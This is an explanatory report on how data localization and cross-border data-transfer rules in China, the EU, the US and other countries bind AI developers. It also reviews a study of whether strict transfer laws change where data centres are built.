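# How data localization and data-flow barriers shape the global distribution of AI capability

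## What data localization is and which stages of AI it touches

Data localization is a legal duty to store or process certain data inside a country. It is one kind of data-flow barrier. Others let data leave only under certain conditions or ban sending it to named countries. Governments wrote most of these rules well before chatbots were in wide use, with bank accounts, telephone records, tax files and personal privacy in mind. The rules matter for artificial intelligence because a developer may gather text from all over the world, train a model on it in one country and serve that model to users in many others, and several of these steps can send data across a border.

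### One hospital record under different rules

There is no agreed definition of data localization. In *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez (2023) note that some writers include any rule that makes sending data abroad harder, since such rules also push firms to keep data at home. They count only explicit requirements to store or process data on national territory, and found 96 such measures in 40 countries in early 2023. Medine (2024), in *Data Localization*, uses a broader definition and counts more than 60 countries. The narrow definition is more useful for AI because it isolates rules that may leave a developer no legal way to send data abroad, whereas a developer can often meet conditions on transfers.

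Suppose a hospital holds a patient's scan and doctor's notes, and a foreign company wants to use them to train or run a diagnostic model. The mildest kind of localization requires the hospital to keep a copy in its own country but lets it send another abroad. Medine calls this mirroring and gives a 2014 Russian law as an example. The foreign company can still get the record, but keeping both copies requires a second server.

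A stricter law requires the record to be kept in the country but lists the circumstances in which it may leave. Australia's electronic health records act does this. Patients and registered providers can open a record from overseas, and the operator of the national system may hold records abroad to run the system if they contain no personal or identifying information. Neither exception, on its face, covers a company looking for training data. The strictest laws require local storage and processing and prohibit transfer unless an authority approves it case by case. More than two-thirds of the measures that Del Giovane and colleagues found were of this kind. Under such a law, the company can train inside the country, send its model to the hospital, or do without the data.

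A transfer restriction, by contrast, lets the record leave the country on conditions, such as a contract, a permit or an approved destination, and doesn't require the hospital to keep anything at home. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a German hospital can send the record to Japan because the EU has found that Japanese law protects personal data adequately. For a country without such a finding, the hospital would normally need a safeguard, such as standard contract clauses, and would remain liable for what the recipient did. A complete ban on transfer has the same effect as a localization rule, because it forces local storage whether or not the law mentions it.

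Data residency is a provider's commitment to keep a customer's data in a chosen region, whether or not a law requires it. The hospital's cloud company might promise to hold the record in Frankfurt because the hospital asked. Where the record is stored does not settle which governments can reach it, because jurisdiction also depends on a company's nationality, its contracts and the reach of foreign statutes, as Maciel (2026) points out in *Data and Digital Trade Law*. The American CLOUD Act, for instance, requires companies to give authorities access to data under a lawful order but does not require them to store it in the United States. A record can also be exported without being moved. Chinese rules from 2022 treat opening a file from abroad as an outbound transfer, so an engineer in Singapore who reads the record on a server in Shanghai counts as exporting it.

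### A scale from no rule to approval of every transfer

Transfer restrictions differ too much for a simple count to be informative. The OECD's *Trade and cross-border data flows* (2018) sorted them into levels from 0 to 6. It did not assign countries to levels, because one country may apply several approaches, such as letting most personal data leave freely while putting conditions on health data. *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026) used a language model to assign each country a level, based on the full text of its main privacy law and definitions of the levels.

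| Level | What the law asks before personal data leave | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | United States (the 1974 Privacy Act covers only federal agencies) |
| 1 | Nothing in advance, but the exporter answers for later misuse | India (2023 act; the government may blacklist destinations) |
| 2 | The exporter judges whether protection abroad is adequate, or relies on consent or a contract | South Africa (2013 act) |
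| 3 | A public authority decides which countries are adequate; consent or contracts serve for the rest | Japan (2015 law) |
| 4 | As level 3, and the exporter stays responsible for how the recipient handles the data | European Union (GDPR) |
| 5 | Free transfer to adequate countries; a regulator must approve the rest | Turkey (2016 law) |
| 6 | Every transfer passes through a government-controlled procedure, often with local storage | China (2021 law) |

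Kässi and Lehdonvirta draw the line between lighter and heavier regimes between levels 3 and 4. At level 3 a company has no further obligations once it uses an approved route, while at level 4 it has to keep monitoring what the foreign recipient does. By the end of 2024, 71 of their 158 countries had adopted a regime at level 4 or stricter.

The ratings sort strict countries from lenient ones fairly well, but a difference of one level between two countries may mean little. A human reviewer who classified 20 randomly chosen laws agreed with the model on all 20. When the researchers reworded the instructions and had the model rate 186 laws again, the exact level matched the original in 85% of cases under one wording and 71% under another. The new ratings stayed on the same side of the level-4 line more often, in 92.5% and 86% of cases.

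The ratings are also designed to cover only economy-wide privacy laws, so they miss other restrictions. Australia gets a 2, even though its health records must stay in the country. The United States gets a 0, which omits recent federal limits on sending bulk sensitive data to "countries of concern". *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), from the legal publisher Chambers, describes those limits alongside China's easing of its own thresholds in 2024. Some ratings also look out of date. Kässi and Lehdonvirta list Saudi Arabia at level 5, but Medine reports that transfers from the country stopped needing the regulator's approval in September 2023.

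The most common figure for the spread of these rules is 172, which Kässi and Lehdonvirta give as the number of countries and autonomous regions that had rules restricting or complicating the transfer of personal data as of 2024. Their source, legal scholar Graham Greenleaf's *172 countries with data privacy laws* (2025), counts countries with a data privacy law of any kind by March 2025. A privacy law need not restrict transfers (the American one at level 0 does not), so 172 is better read as a rough ceiling on the number of countries that restrict transfers through privacy law. The total also depends on which laws are counted, and *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, by Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey, includes only comprehensive ones. The growth is clearer than the total, with Greenleaf finding an average of 5.4 new countries a year since 2020, compared with 3.3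 a year since Sweden passed the first national law in 1973.

### Why governments adopt such rules

Privacy is the most common justification for data localization. A government that gives its citizens rights over their data does not want companies to escape those rights by moving the data abroad. Officials also cite security, arguing that foreign agents will find it harder to reach servers on home soil, or that critical systems will keep running if a link abroad fails. Medine says landlocked Rwanda has some reason to want local backups because its data cables run through Uganda and Tanzania, though he thinks the risk is low.

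Police, tax inspectors and bank supervisors need access to records, but storing them in the country is only one way to provide it. Denmark required companies to keep their accounts in the country until 2015, when it began requiring instead that authorities have access to them wherever they are stored. Brazil lets banks use foreign cloud services if, among other conditions, its central bank has an information-sharing agreement with the supervisor in the other country. Maciel notes that the rationale of easy state access can also serve censorship.

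Governments also use localization as industrial policy, hoping that if data have to stay in the country, local firms will get the business of storing them and perhaps the chance to build products from them. Maciel finds the record mixed and doubts the reasoning, because most of the value in digital markets goes to whoever owns the platforms, algorithms and intellectual property, and those owners need not be where the servers are.

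Fear of foreign leverage has grown alongside these older motives. Kässi and Lehdonvirta connect this fear to "weaponised interdependence", in which a state uses its control over shared networks to spy on or coerce others. US limits on bulk data come from a related worry that rivals will use American data to erode the country's technological lead.

A government's motive is often hard to identify because, as Del Giovane and colleagues observe, it may cite cybersecurity while protecting its own industry. The motive matters for AI because it affects which data a rule covers. A rule meant to protect privacy will usually stop restricting data once nobody can identify the people in them, while a rule with industrial or strategic aims may cover maps, factory data or whatever an authority classes as "important". *A Preliminary Mapping of Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Flow of Non-Personal Data*,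 by López González, Del Giovane and Ferencz, reports a five-fold increase over a decade in measures on non-personal data, although its count includes measures that promote sharing as well as those that forbid it.

### Where data enter an AI system

The OECD's *Mapping relevant data collection mechanisms for AI training*, as summarised by the CADE project, covers information from users, voluntary donations, commercial licences, open datasets and large-scale web scraping. Cross-border transfer rules apply much more clearly to some of these methods than to others, because they regulate an exporter, meaning whoever controls the data and decides to send them abroad. When a crawler in Virginia copies a public page from a server in Lyon, nobody in Lyon makes that decision, so a transfer rule is hard to apply, even if privacy or copyright law still covers the copying. A hospital that licenses its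 scans to a foreign company is clearly an exporter, and probably has a sector regulator as well. Even in that case, transfer rules may not be the main obstacle. According to *Rethinking AI data from scraping to sustainable and ethical data sharing*, an essay on the OECD's AI site, much valuable data stays on private servers because its holders worry about legal risk and confidentiality.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses mostly public text. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists notable sources in its *Training Data Summary* (2026), including Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and datasets from the sharing sites GitHub and HuggingFace. It describes the data for its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models as a mix of public internet information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Anyone can download Common Crawl, and data centres around the world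 already hold copies. A new localization law could not retrieve those copies, and a requirement to keep a copy of data in the country would not stop its newspapers and forums from publishing on the open web. Localization therefore has little effect on most pretraining text and mainly affects data that were never public.

That conclusion needs some care, because public text contains personal data, and the private datasets in the mix may come from countries with strict rules. Outsiders also know only part of what goes into the training data. When enforcement of the EU's requirement to publish training summaries began in August 2026, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* assessed 39 summaries and found that another 20 had not been published. The OECD also counts AI models themselves as data, because training encodes information from the training set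 in the model. On that view, a rule that keeps records in a country might also restrict the export of a model trained on them.

Post-training shapes how a model behaves, using written examples, people's ratings of its answers, and practice tasks. Much of this material comes from paid contractors or other models. It contains few personal details and the developer usually owns it, so rules on moving data across borders seldom restrict its use. The rules matter when a developer wants to train a model on its users' conversations, or on confidential data for specialized tasks such as reading medical scans or detecting fraud in bank transfers.

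Rules on cross-border data most directly affect inference, the running of a finished model. If a doctor in one country types a patient's history into an assistant whose servers are in another, every request transfers health data across a border. To avoid this, the provider can put servers in the doctor's country, or the hospital can run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, on its own machines. Both options bring the trained model into the country instead of sending the record out, so a strict rule can move inference there without changing where training happens.

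Providers also keep logs of requests and answers to fix faults and detect abuse. Storage duties apply to these logs as they do to other data, but logs are hard to sort because a single conversation may contain a recipe, a diagnosis and a client's bank details. They closely fit the OECD's warning in its 2018 paper that when firms cannot separate personal data from the rest, a rule about personal data in effect applies to all of it.

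Data localization affects some kinds of model evaluation but not others. Public benchmarks can be used in any country. But checking whether a model reads scans correctly for patients in Nairobi requires scans from Nairobi, and finding out how somebody misused a model requires logs of its use. Rules on cross-border data transfers restrict both kinds of data.

### Data among the other inputs

To build a capable model, a developer needs data, compute (the processing power of specialised chips in data centres), capital to pay for it and people who know how to use it. The other inputs can outweigh the effect of a data rule. Kässi and Lehdonvirta caution that training the most advanced models takes chips that are concentrated in a few places and, in some countries, subject to export controls. A restriction on data transfers could therefore lead to more data centres at home but leave a country as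 dependent as before on foreign compute for frontier AI. When AI changes after a data rule, the real cause may also be chips, money or talent. Few studies measure AI models directly; most measure something related, such as data centres, patents or apps.

There are three questions to answer. Do data-flow barriers change where companies build the most capable models? Do they change how well models work for people whose languages or medical records are scarce in the training data? And do separate data regimes help or hinder countries trying to work together on AI safety?

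## How the rules of China, the European Union, the United States and others bind AI developers

Suppose an American developer runs a chatbot with two million users in each of Shanghai, Berlin and Chicago. It stores their conversations and wants to train its next model on all of them in one cluster, a large group of linked AI chips, in Iowa. The largest American labs do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so the Shanghai part is hypothetical, but it shows how the three main legal regimes would apply to a single decision. Under Chinese law, the requirements depend first on how many people's data leave the country and how sensitive those data are. EU law requires one justification for training on the conversations and another for sending them abroad. American law sets no general limit on data exports, and its restrictions depend on whether people or companies tied to a few rival states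 could get access to the data.

### China: counting people, then choosing a route

China regulates data through three laws. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires operators of "critical information infrastructure", such as power grids, banks and telephone networks, to store personal information and important data in China. The Data Security Law of 2021 puts other companies' exports of important data under state control. The Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, gives people rights over their data and extends the storage duty to any company that handles more personal information than a limit set by the regulator. Slides from PCPD, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, compare these duties. According to the slides, accessing data from abroad also counts as an export, unless the data is public information or a web page.

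A company in China that wants to send personal information abroad can undergo a security assessment by the national regulator, sign a standard contract with the recipient, or obtain certification from an approved body. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (2024) set the volume thresholds for these options, and the count restarts every 1 January.

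| What the company sends abroad in a year | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary personal information on fewer than 100,000 people | None of the three routes |
| Ordinary information on 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive information on fewer than 10,000 | A standard contract or certification |
| Ordinary information on 1 million people or more, or sensitive information on 10,000 or more | A security assessment |
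| Any important data, or any personal information from a critical infrastructure operator | A security assessment |

These limits are much looser than the ones they replaced. Under the 2022 rules, ordinary information on 100,000 people was enough to trigger an assessment, and the count ran from the start of the previous year. In *数据跨境流动新规正式生效*, the lawyers 解, 陈 and 刘 (2024) call the sharper distinction between sensitive and ordinary information the biggest change from the regulator's earlier draft. For chat logs, that distinction matters more than the threshold of one million people. Chinese law treats information about health, finances, religion and movements as sensitive, as well as any information about a child under 14. A chatbot with two million users would almost certainly hold such details on more than 10,000 of them.

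The Cyberspace Administration of China's *数据出境安全评估办法* (2022) sets out the procedure for a security assessment. The company first assesses the purpose and necessity of the export, the amount and sensitivity of the data, the recipient's ability to protect them, and the risk of a leak or misuse. It files the result with the provincial office, which has five working days to check that the papers are complete. The national regulator then has seven working days to accept the case and 45 to decide it, with extensions for complicated cases. An approval lasts three years. Whichever export route it uses, the company must also tell users about the transfer, obtain separate consent where it relies on consent, and assess the effect on their privacy. These duties apply even to exporters below the lowest threshold.

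The 2024 provisions contain several exemptions. Companies may export personal information without using any of the three routes if a contract with the user makes the export necessary, as when somebody books a foreign hotel. Sending a user's question to a model abroad might qualify, but it would be hard to argue that training on the conversation months later was necessary to answer the question. Free trade zones may also draw up "negative lists" of data that must go through one of the routes, and companies in the zone can export everything else without one.

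A foreign developer with no office in China might fall outside China's rules on outbound data transfers, because its users send their messages straight to servers abroad and no Chinese company exports the data. The law firm Han Kun (2022) leaned towards the view that such direct collection needed no security assessment, but warned that the regulator had not settled the point. The regulator's revised filing guide of March 2024 largely closed this gap by listing the processing of Chinese residents' data abroad among outbound transfers.

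"Important data" means, roughly, data that could harm national security, the economy or public health if they leaked. Companies previously had to guess whether theirs qualified. Since 2024 they need not treat data as important for export purposes unless an authority has identified them as such, either by notifying the company or in a published list. Data that are neither personal nor important can in principle leave China freely, as Geopolitechs' *China Further Clarify Its Outbound Data flow Policy* explains. The lists are still growing. A national standard of March 2024 gives each industry's regulator a framework for its own catalogue, and the industry ministry's guidelines took effect in April 2025. Ordinary chatbot conversations probably contain no important data, but the logs of a chatbot used by engineers at a mapping company could.

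China amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. The amendments raise the maximum fine to 10 million yuan, cover more conduct abroad that harms China's cybersecurity, and add an article on AI that promises state support for training data and computing infrastructure, along with ethical rules and risk monitoring. They do not change the thresholds for data exports. New measures that took effect the same day set out how certification works, making this little-used route for exporting personal data more practical. Separate regulations on network data, in force since January 2025, require providers of generative AI to manage the security of their training data.

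It is disputed how predictable China's data rules are in practice. Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, argues that companies must classify, store and seek approval for data while the state faces no comparable limits on its own access. He adds that the lead regulator is both a government agency and a Communist Party body, so outsiders cannot tell policy from politics. But Cory is a trade consultant who campaigns for free data flows, and the 2024 thresholds are precise enough for a company to work out which route it needs. Chinese authorities do enforce the rules, even for ordinary transfers within a corporate group. In September 2025 they penalised the fashion house Dior for sending personal information to its French parent without approval.

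### The European Union: separate permission to train and to transfer

Under the GDPR, a developer needs a lawful ground for using the Berlin conversations. For training, companies usually rely on "legitimate interest", which requires them to show that they have a genuine purpose, that they need personal data to achieve it, and that users' rights do not outweigh it. Consent is the main alternative. Using details about health, religion or sexuality requires a further exception. These requirements apply wherever the cluster is, including in Berlin.

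The data can then leave the EU freely for a country with an adequacy decision. For other countries, most companies use standard contractual clauses, which the European Commission wrote and which the exporter and recipient sign unaltered. The exporter must also check whether laws in the destination country, especially surveillance laws, would prevent the recipient from complying with the clauses. If they would, the exporter must add protections that solve the problem or keep the data in the EU. Encryption helps when a foreign server only stores the data, but it helps much less with training because the cluster normally has to process the text unencrypted.

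The EU's partial adequacy decision for American recipients, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework of 2023, covers only companies that publicly commit to its principles. More than 3,700 were taking part in November 2026 (Duball, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, 2026). The framework is in force, but its future is uncertain. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, struck down its two predecessors in 2015 and 2020 because American surveillance fell short of EU standards on privacy and redress (WilmerHale, *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, 2025). A lower EU court upheld the present version on 3 September 2025. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, appealed, asking the Court of Justice to set that judgment aside and annul the Commission's decision (EUR-Lex, *Appeal brought on 31 October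 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025). The appeal was still pending in late November 2026.

A US Supreme Court ruling is a newer threat to the framework. *Trump v. Slaughter* upheld the president's removal, without cause, of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces companies' commitments under the framework. The privacy campaign group noyb contends in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the FTC has lost the independence on which the framework depends. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national privacy regulators, asked the Commission in July 2026 to review the framework. Officials on both sides told Duball's audience at a November conference that they saw no practical effect, and the Commission's representative added that the ruling does not affect the standard contract clauses. These officials run the framework and have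 an interest in defending it. A careful developer would sign the standard clauses as well, although another judgment against American surveillance would cast doubt on those too.

A trained model may contain some of the personal data in its training set. In an opinion of December 2024, the EDPB concluded that models are not always anonymous and that regulators must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract a person's training data from it, or obtain them through queries, is insignificant, given all the means reasonably likely to be used. The developer must document why the model meets this test. Hamburg's data protection authority, by contrast, had argued earlier that year that a language model stores no personal data because its parameters record statistical relations between fragments of words. On the EDPB's reasoning, if a model has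 memorised conversations, copying it from Berlin to Iowa could itself be a transfer of personal data, in which case training it in Europe would not be enough to free it for export.

The Digital Omnibus, a package that the Commission proposed in November 2025, would change the rule on lawful grounds. A discussion paper from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, describes a new Article 88c that would let companies use personal data to develop and run AI systems on the basis of legitimate interest, along with a new exception for sensitive data. The member states opposed the article in April 2026, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported the matter as closed. But the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October included a version of the article, numbered 88bis, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

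Supporters and opponents read that text very differently. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports clarifications of the lawful ground and safeguards for sensitive data in AI training. The Council also kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. noyb's *AI* calls the article a "digital expropriation" that would make almost any use of personal data lawful if it happened "in the context of AI", including decades-old messages from people who never used the company's products. The group concedes that the text refers to the existing right to object, but says this right would apply anyway. If noyb is right, the article would make the Berlin logs much easier to train on but no easier to send to Iowa, because it concerns the ground for using data and leaves the transfer conditions in place.

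For now the GDPR applies unchanged. The European Parliament and the Council have an equal say on the proposed changes, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, and Parliament has not settled its position. Its talks paused in early December 2026 over divisions inside the largest party group, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a page by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. A companion proposal on the AI Act, the EU's law on AI products, moved much faster. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced its approval in June. The deal makes it easier for companies to comply with the AI Act but does not settle when they may train on personal data.

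### The United States: who can get access

No general federal law stops an American company from sending ordinary user data to Ireland or Japan. The main restriction is a Justice Department rule that took effect on 8 April 2025, with auditing and record-keeping duties following in October. It names six countries of concern: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also applies to "covered persons", including companies based in those countries, companies at least half owned by them, people who work for either, and anyone who mainly lives there.

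The rule covers Americans' sensitive data in "bulk", measured over any twelve months. Human genomes count as bulk at more than 100 people, biometric identifiers and precise location at more than 1,000 people or devices, health or financial data at more than 10,000 people, and linked identifiers such as account names and device numbers at more than 100,000. The rule still applies after a company has anonymised or encrypted the data, whereas truly anonymous data fall outside the Chinese and European privacy laws. The Justice Department reasons that a hostile state could combine such records with others and identify people again.

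Above the threshold, a company may not sell or license bulk data to a covered person. It may hire covered persons, buy services from them or take their investment if it meets federal security requirements, which aim to keep those persons from seeing identifiable data in readable form. If it sells the data to any other foreign buyer, the contract must forbid resale to a country of concern.

In one of the rule's examples, an American company trains a chatbot on bulk health data, and the chatbot can reproduce some of those data in its answers. The company then sells subscriptions worldwide, including to covered persons. The Justice Department treats this as a prohibited sale of data, even though the subscription gives no explicit access to the training set, because the company knew or should have known that users could extract the data. Like the EDPB's test, this one depends on whether someone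 can recover personal data from the model. However, the American rule restricts only certain recipients, so customers in most of the world can still receive a model that leaks its training data.

### Russia, India and Vietnam

Other countries control data at different stages, and Russia does so at collection. Since July 2025, companies collecting Russian citizens' personal data may not use databases abroad to record or store it at that stage. They must put it in a Russian database first and can then send a copy abroad after notifying the regulator, which may forbid the transfer. A developer could therefore still train abroad on Russian users' chats, but it would need a server in Russia and would face some legal risk.

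India's 2023 data protection act allows transfers of personal data to any destination the government has not blacklisted. New rules in November 2025 let the government specify data that the largest companies must keep in India. Most obligations do not start until May 2027. The act also exempts personal data that people have made public themselves, which is unusually generous to developers who train on text from the web.

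Vietnam checks data transfers after they begin. Under a law in force since January 2026, a company must file an assessment of a cross-border transfer within 60 days of starting it, and the authorities can inspect and halt the transfer. Fines for breaking the transfer rules can reach 5% of the previous year's revenue. A developer can start training without waiting for permission, unlike under a Chinese security assessment, but it may be ordered to stop after it has spent money on training.

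### Trade agreements and American pressure

Trade agreements bind governments and give developers no permissions directly, but they can limit the data rules a government may adopt. Agreements vary a good deal in how strict these limits are. Maciel distinguishes between agreements that restrict a country's power to block data flows and agreements that create regulated channels for sharing data.

The Trans-Pacific pact known as the CPTPP, whose members include Japan, Vietnam and the United Kingdom, requires governments to let companies transfer data for their business and bars them from requiring the use of local computing facilities. Exceptions must serve a legitimate public policy aim and go no further than necessary. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada is stricter because its ban on localization omits that public policy exception. The Regional Comprehensive Economic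 Partnership, which includes China, has similar clauses, but each government decides for itself what is necessary, and other members cannot dispute measures that it considers essential to its security. China can therefore be a member and keep its security assessments.

For years the United States pushed for the strict clause everywhere. In October 2023 it withdrew its support at the World Trade Organization (WTO) for proposals on free data flows, localization and protecting source code, saying Congress needed room to regulate large technology companies. The text negotiators settled in July 2024 contains no binding commitment on free data flows and no ban on localization. Cory wants the United States to return to those talks with a clear position.

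Under President Trump, the United States has resumed pressing other countries to loosen limits on data transfers, mostly outside the WTO. In a July 2025 trade framework, Indonesia agreed to recognise the United States as a country that protects personal data adequately, which would make it easier to transfer data from Indonesia to the United States. In February 2026, Reuters reported that a State Department cable had told American diplomats to lobby against other countries' data-sovereignty laws, partly on the ground that such laws could hamper AI services. Meanwhile, the Justice Department's rule restricts transfers of Americans' data to China. The two policies are compatible if the aim is to keep data moving towards American companies and away from rivals, but they make it harder for Washington to present free data flow as a general principle.

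### Training in Iowa

With two million users in Shanghai, the developer is above the million-person threshold and needs a Chinese security assessment before it sends the logs to Iowa. If it exported the logs of only 90,000 users and removed everything sensitive, it would not need a security assessment, contract or certification, though it would still have to notify users and carry out a privacy assessment. But people mention illnesses, debts and children in passing, and if a filter missed such details for even one user, the export would need a contract or certification. Full anonymisation would take the logs outside the law on personal information, but it is hard to do with free text because a job, a street and a diagnosis together can identify someone. Moving the cluster from Iowa to Frankfurt would not change the Chinese requirements.

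To train on the Berlin logs, the developer must show that legitimate interest covers the training or obtain consent, and it must find an exception for the sensitive data. If an Irish subsidiary holds the logs, it can send them to its American parent under standard contractual clauses, or under the Data Privacy Framework if the parent has joined. If Berliners deal directly with the American parent, EDPB guidelines do not treat the messages they send as transfers, because a transfer requires an exporting company, but the parent must still follow the rest of the GDPR. China's revised filing guide does treat such direct collection as a transfer, so the same corporate structure can be subject to transfer rules in Shanghai but not in Berlin.

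No federal transfer rule restricts moving the Chicago logs to Iowa. The developer must keep the promises in its privacy policy, which the FTC can enforce, and obey state laws, such as the Illinois statute on voiceprints and other biometric data. The Justice Department's rule applies only if the developer gives covered persons access, which it might do without noticing. For example, an engineer who lives in Shanghai and logs in to the Iowa cluster is a covered person. If the Chicago logs contain health details on more than 10,000 people, the developer must meet the federal security requirements before employing her with that access. If she can also open the Berlin logs, the developer needs a basis for transferring those to China.

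### Training in China

If the developer instead builds the cluster outside Shanghai, it no longer needs an export route for the Shanghai logs. It must still have a lawful ground for training on them. Chinese law does not offer the broad "legitimate interest" ground that European companies use, so in practice the developer will often need consent.

Conversations from Berlin would be the hard ones to send to China, because China has no EU adequacy decision. The developer would need standard contractual clauses and an assessment of Chinese law showing that Chinese authorities could not obtain the conversations in ways that EU law forbids. It could not rely on encryption while the cluster was processing them. In May 2025, Ireland's regulator fined TikTok 530 million euros, most of it because the company had not established that European users' data received equivalent protection when staff in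 China accessed them remotely. Those data were mainly on servers outside China, so copying whole chat logs to a Chinese cluster would be harder to defend.

For Chicago, the answer depends on who runs the cluster. Giving the logs to a Chinese company to train its own model would be a prohibited sale or licence if they contain bulk sensitive data. Renting the cluster from a Chinese cloud provider would be a restricted service agreement, lawful only if the provider's staff could not see identifiable data. That condition is hard to meet when the provider controls the machines that process readable text. A Chinese subsidiary of the developer is also a covered person. The rule's exemption for dealings within a corporate group covers routine administration such as payroll, but not model training.

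If the developer overcomes these obstacles, it still has to get the finished model out of China. The 2024 Chinese provisions exempt foreign data that come in for processing and leave again, but only if no Chinese personal information is added during processing. Training on the Berlin and Chicago logs alone could qualify, but if the Shanghai logs were added, any personal information in the output would have to qualify under the ordinary thresholds. The provisions do not mention model weights, so it is unclear from them whether exporting a model that has memorised some Shanghai conversations counts as exporting personal information.

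## Whether transfer rules move data centres and computing power

A company that cannot easily send data abroad can process it in the country where it was collected, but it needs computers there to do so. Strict transfer rules might therefore lead to more data centres in the countries that adopt them. They might also lead to fewer, because they raise the cost of using data, and a company that uses less data needs less computing. In the April 2026 version of the main study on this question, Kässi and Lehdonvirta find that strict rules were followed by more data centres in countries with large consumer-facing industries, but they find no clear effect across all countries. They count data centres of every kind and do not measure AI.

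### Comparing countries before and after a strict law

The study follows 158 countries from 2010 to 2024 and compares the 71 that adopted a strict law (level 4 or above) with the rest. It measures the net change in each country's number of data centres each year, using a commercial property database. The database relies on company filings, so it covers large listed operators best and may miss government sites and small local ones.

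The study uses an event-study design, which compares each adopting country with countries that had no such law at the time. A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading because data centres multiplied in much of the world during these years. For example, if a country opened four data centres a year before its law and seven a year afterwards, while countries without a strict law went from three a year to five, the estimated effect of the law would be one extra data centre a year (the adopter's increase of three minus the others' increase of two).

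Kässi and Lehdonvirta make this comparison separately for each group of countries that adopted a strict law in the same year, then average the groups' results for each year since adoption. They never use a country that already has a strict law as the benchmark for a later adopter, because that law may still be changing the country's numbers.

The method works only if the adopters would otherwise have followed the same path as the other countries. Nobody can observe that directly, but a gap that was already opening before the laws would cast doubt on it. In nearly all of the study's estimates, the differences between the two groups stay close to zero in the years before adoption. That makes a boom already building before the laws an unlikely explanation, though it doesn't rule out a government tightening its law just as it expects a wave of investment.

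### Extra sites in consumer-facing economies

| Countries compared | Extra sites a year after a strict law | Standard error | Adopters' yearly mean before the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.68 | 0.97 | 3.19 |
| More consumer-facing half | 1.33 | 0.66 | 3.98 |
| Less consumer-facing half | 0.08 | 0.29 | 2.18 |
| Higher-GDP half | 1.05 | 0.58 | 4.81 |
| Lower-GDP half | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| More populous half | 1.12 | 1.49 | 4.70 |
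| Less populous half | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.70 |

The standard error measures how far chance could have moved an estimate, and the true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate. For all countries together, that range runs from a loss of about 1.3 sites a year to a gain of about 2.6, so the average is of little use. In the more consumer-facing half, the estimate is a third above the earlier mean, and the range barely excludes zero.

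A country's industries are more "consumer-facing" when fewer production steps separate them from the final buyer. A retailer, for example, is closer to the buyer than a mine is. The study assumes that industries closer to the buyer handle more personal data and so would be harmed more by limits on transfers, but it does not directly measure how much data they handle.

Poorer countries show almost no response. Little could have changed, because the adopters in this group were opening about one recorded data centre every 25 years on average before their laws. Companies there face the same legal duties as companies in rich countries, but lack the customers or power supply that would make a local site profitable.

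Counting sites ignores their size, so the study repeats the analysis using backup power capacity, a rough measure of how large a data centre is. In the consumer-facing half, strict laws were followed by an extra 78.7 megawatts (MW) of new capacity a year, compared with an earlier mean of 17.3 MW. The estimate for all countries is 21.5 MW, with a standard error of 32.3 MW.

The direction of the consumer-facing effect is more believable than its size. A third more sites and more than five times the capacity would mean that the typical new site had become about four times as big, and a privacy law is an unlikely explanation for that. The comparison with other countries removes growth common to all of them, but countries with strict rules may have built giant sites faster for other reasons. The capacity data also list each site's latest known size under the year it opened, so they assign later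 expansions to the wrong year.

### Other explanations and weak points

Governments often adopt several digital policies at once. If a country passed a strict data law in the same year as a tax break for data centres, the tax break could have caused any change in where data centres were built. Kässi and Lehdonvirta test for this using cryptocurrency mining sites, which also need power, land and network connections but process no personal data. They find no effect of the laws on these sites. The test is useful but incomplete, since a government may offer cloud companies incentives that it does not offer cryptocurrency miners.

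Two further checks support the view that the data rules are the cause. Where there is an effect, it grows as the study narrows its definition of a strict law from level 3 and above to level 4 and then to level 5, although few countries remain at level 5. The estimates also hardly change after adjusting for how well each state enforces its laws.

The extra sites might also have displaced openings in neighbouring countries. The study adds up openings in the other countries of each adopter's region and finds no change after the law. It presents this as evidence against displacement within the EU, such as investment moving from Germany to Ireland or Finland. But the United Nations scheme of 22 regions it uses puts Germany in Western Europe and Ireland and Finland in Northern Europe, so the test would miss that move.

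The study does not test for shifts between continents. It treats them as unlikely because a signal between continents typically takes more than 80 to 100 milliseconds, compared with under 20 within a region, and many services need a fast response. That argument applies to a chatbot or a payment system, but not to training a model, which can run for weeks far from any user.

The study's main statistical weakness is that it tests six subgroups, which makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. For the consumer-facing half, the probability of a result this strong without any real effect is 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Correcting for the six tests raises it to 0.18, so the result is no longer significant.

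The estimate becomes significant again, at 0.001, when the study caps each country's yearly openings at that country's 95th percentile to limit outliers. Because each series is short, the cap mainly lowers the country's busiest year. The estimate changes little, from 1.33 to 1.48, which supports the study's view that extreme years add noise rather than create the effect. Still, 68% of the yearly observations have no new sites and one has 189, so confidence in the main finding depends on how one treats a few exceptional years.

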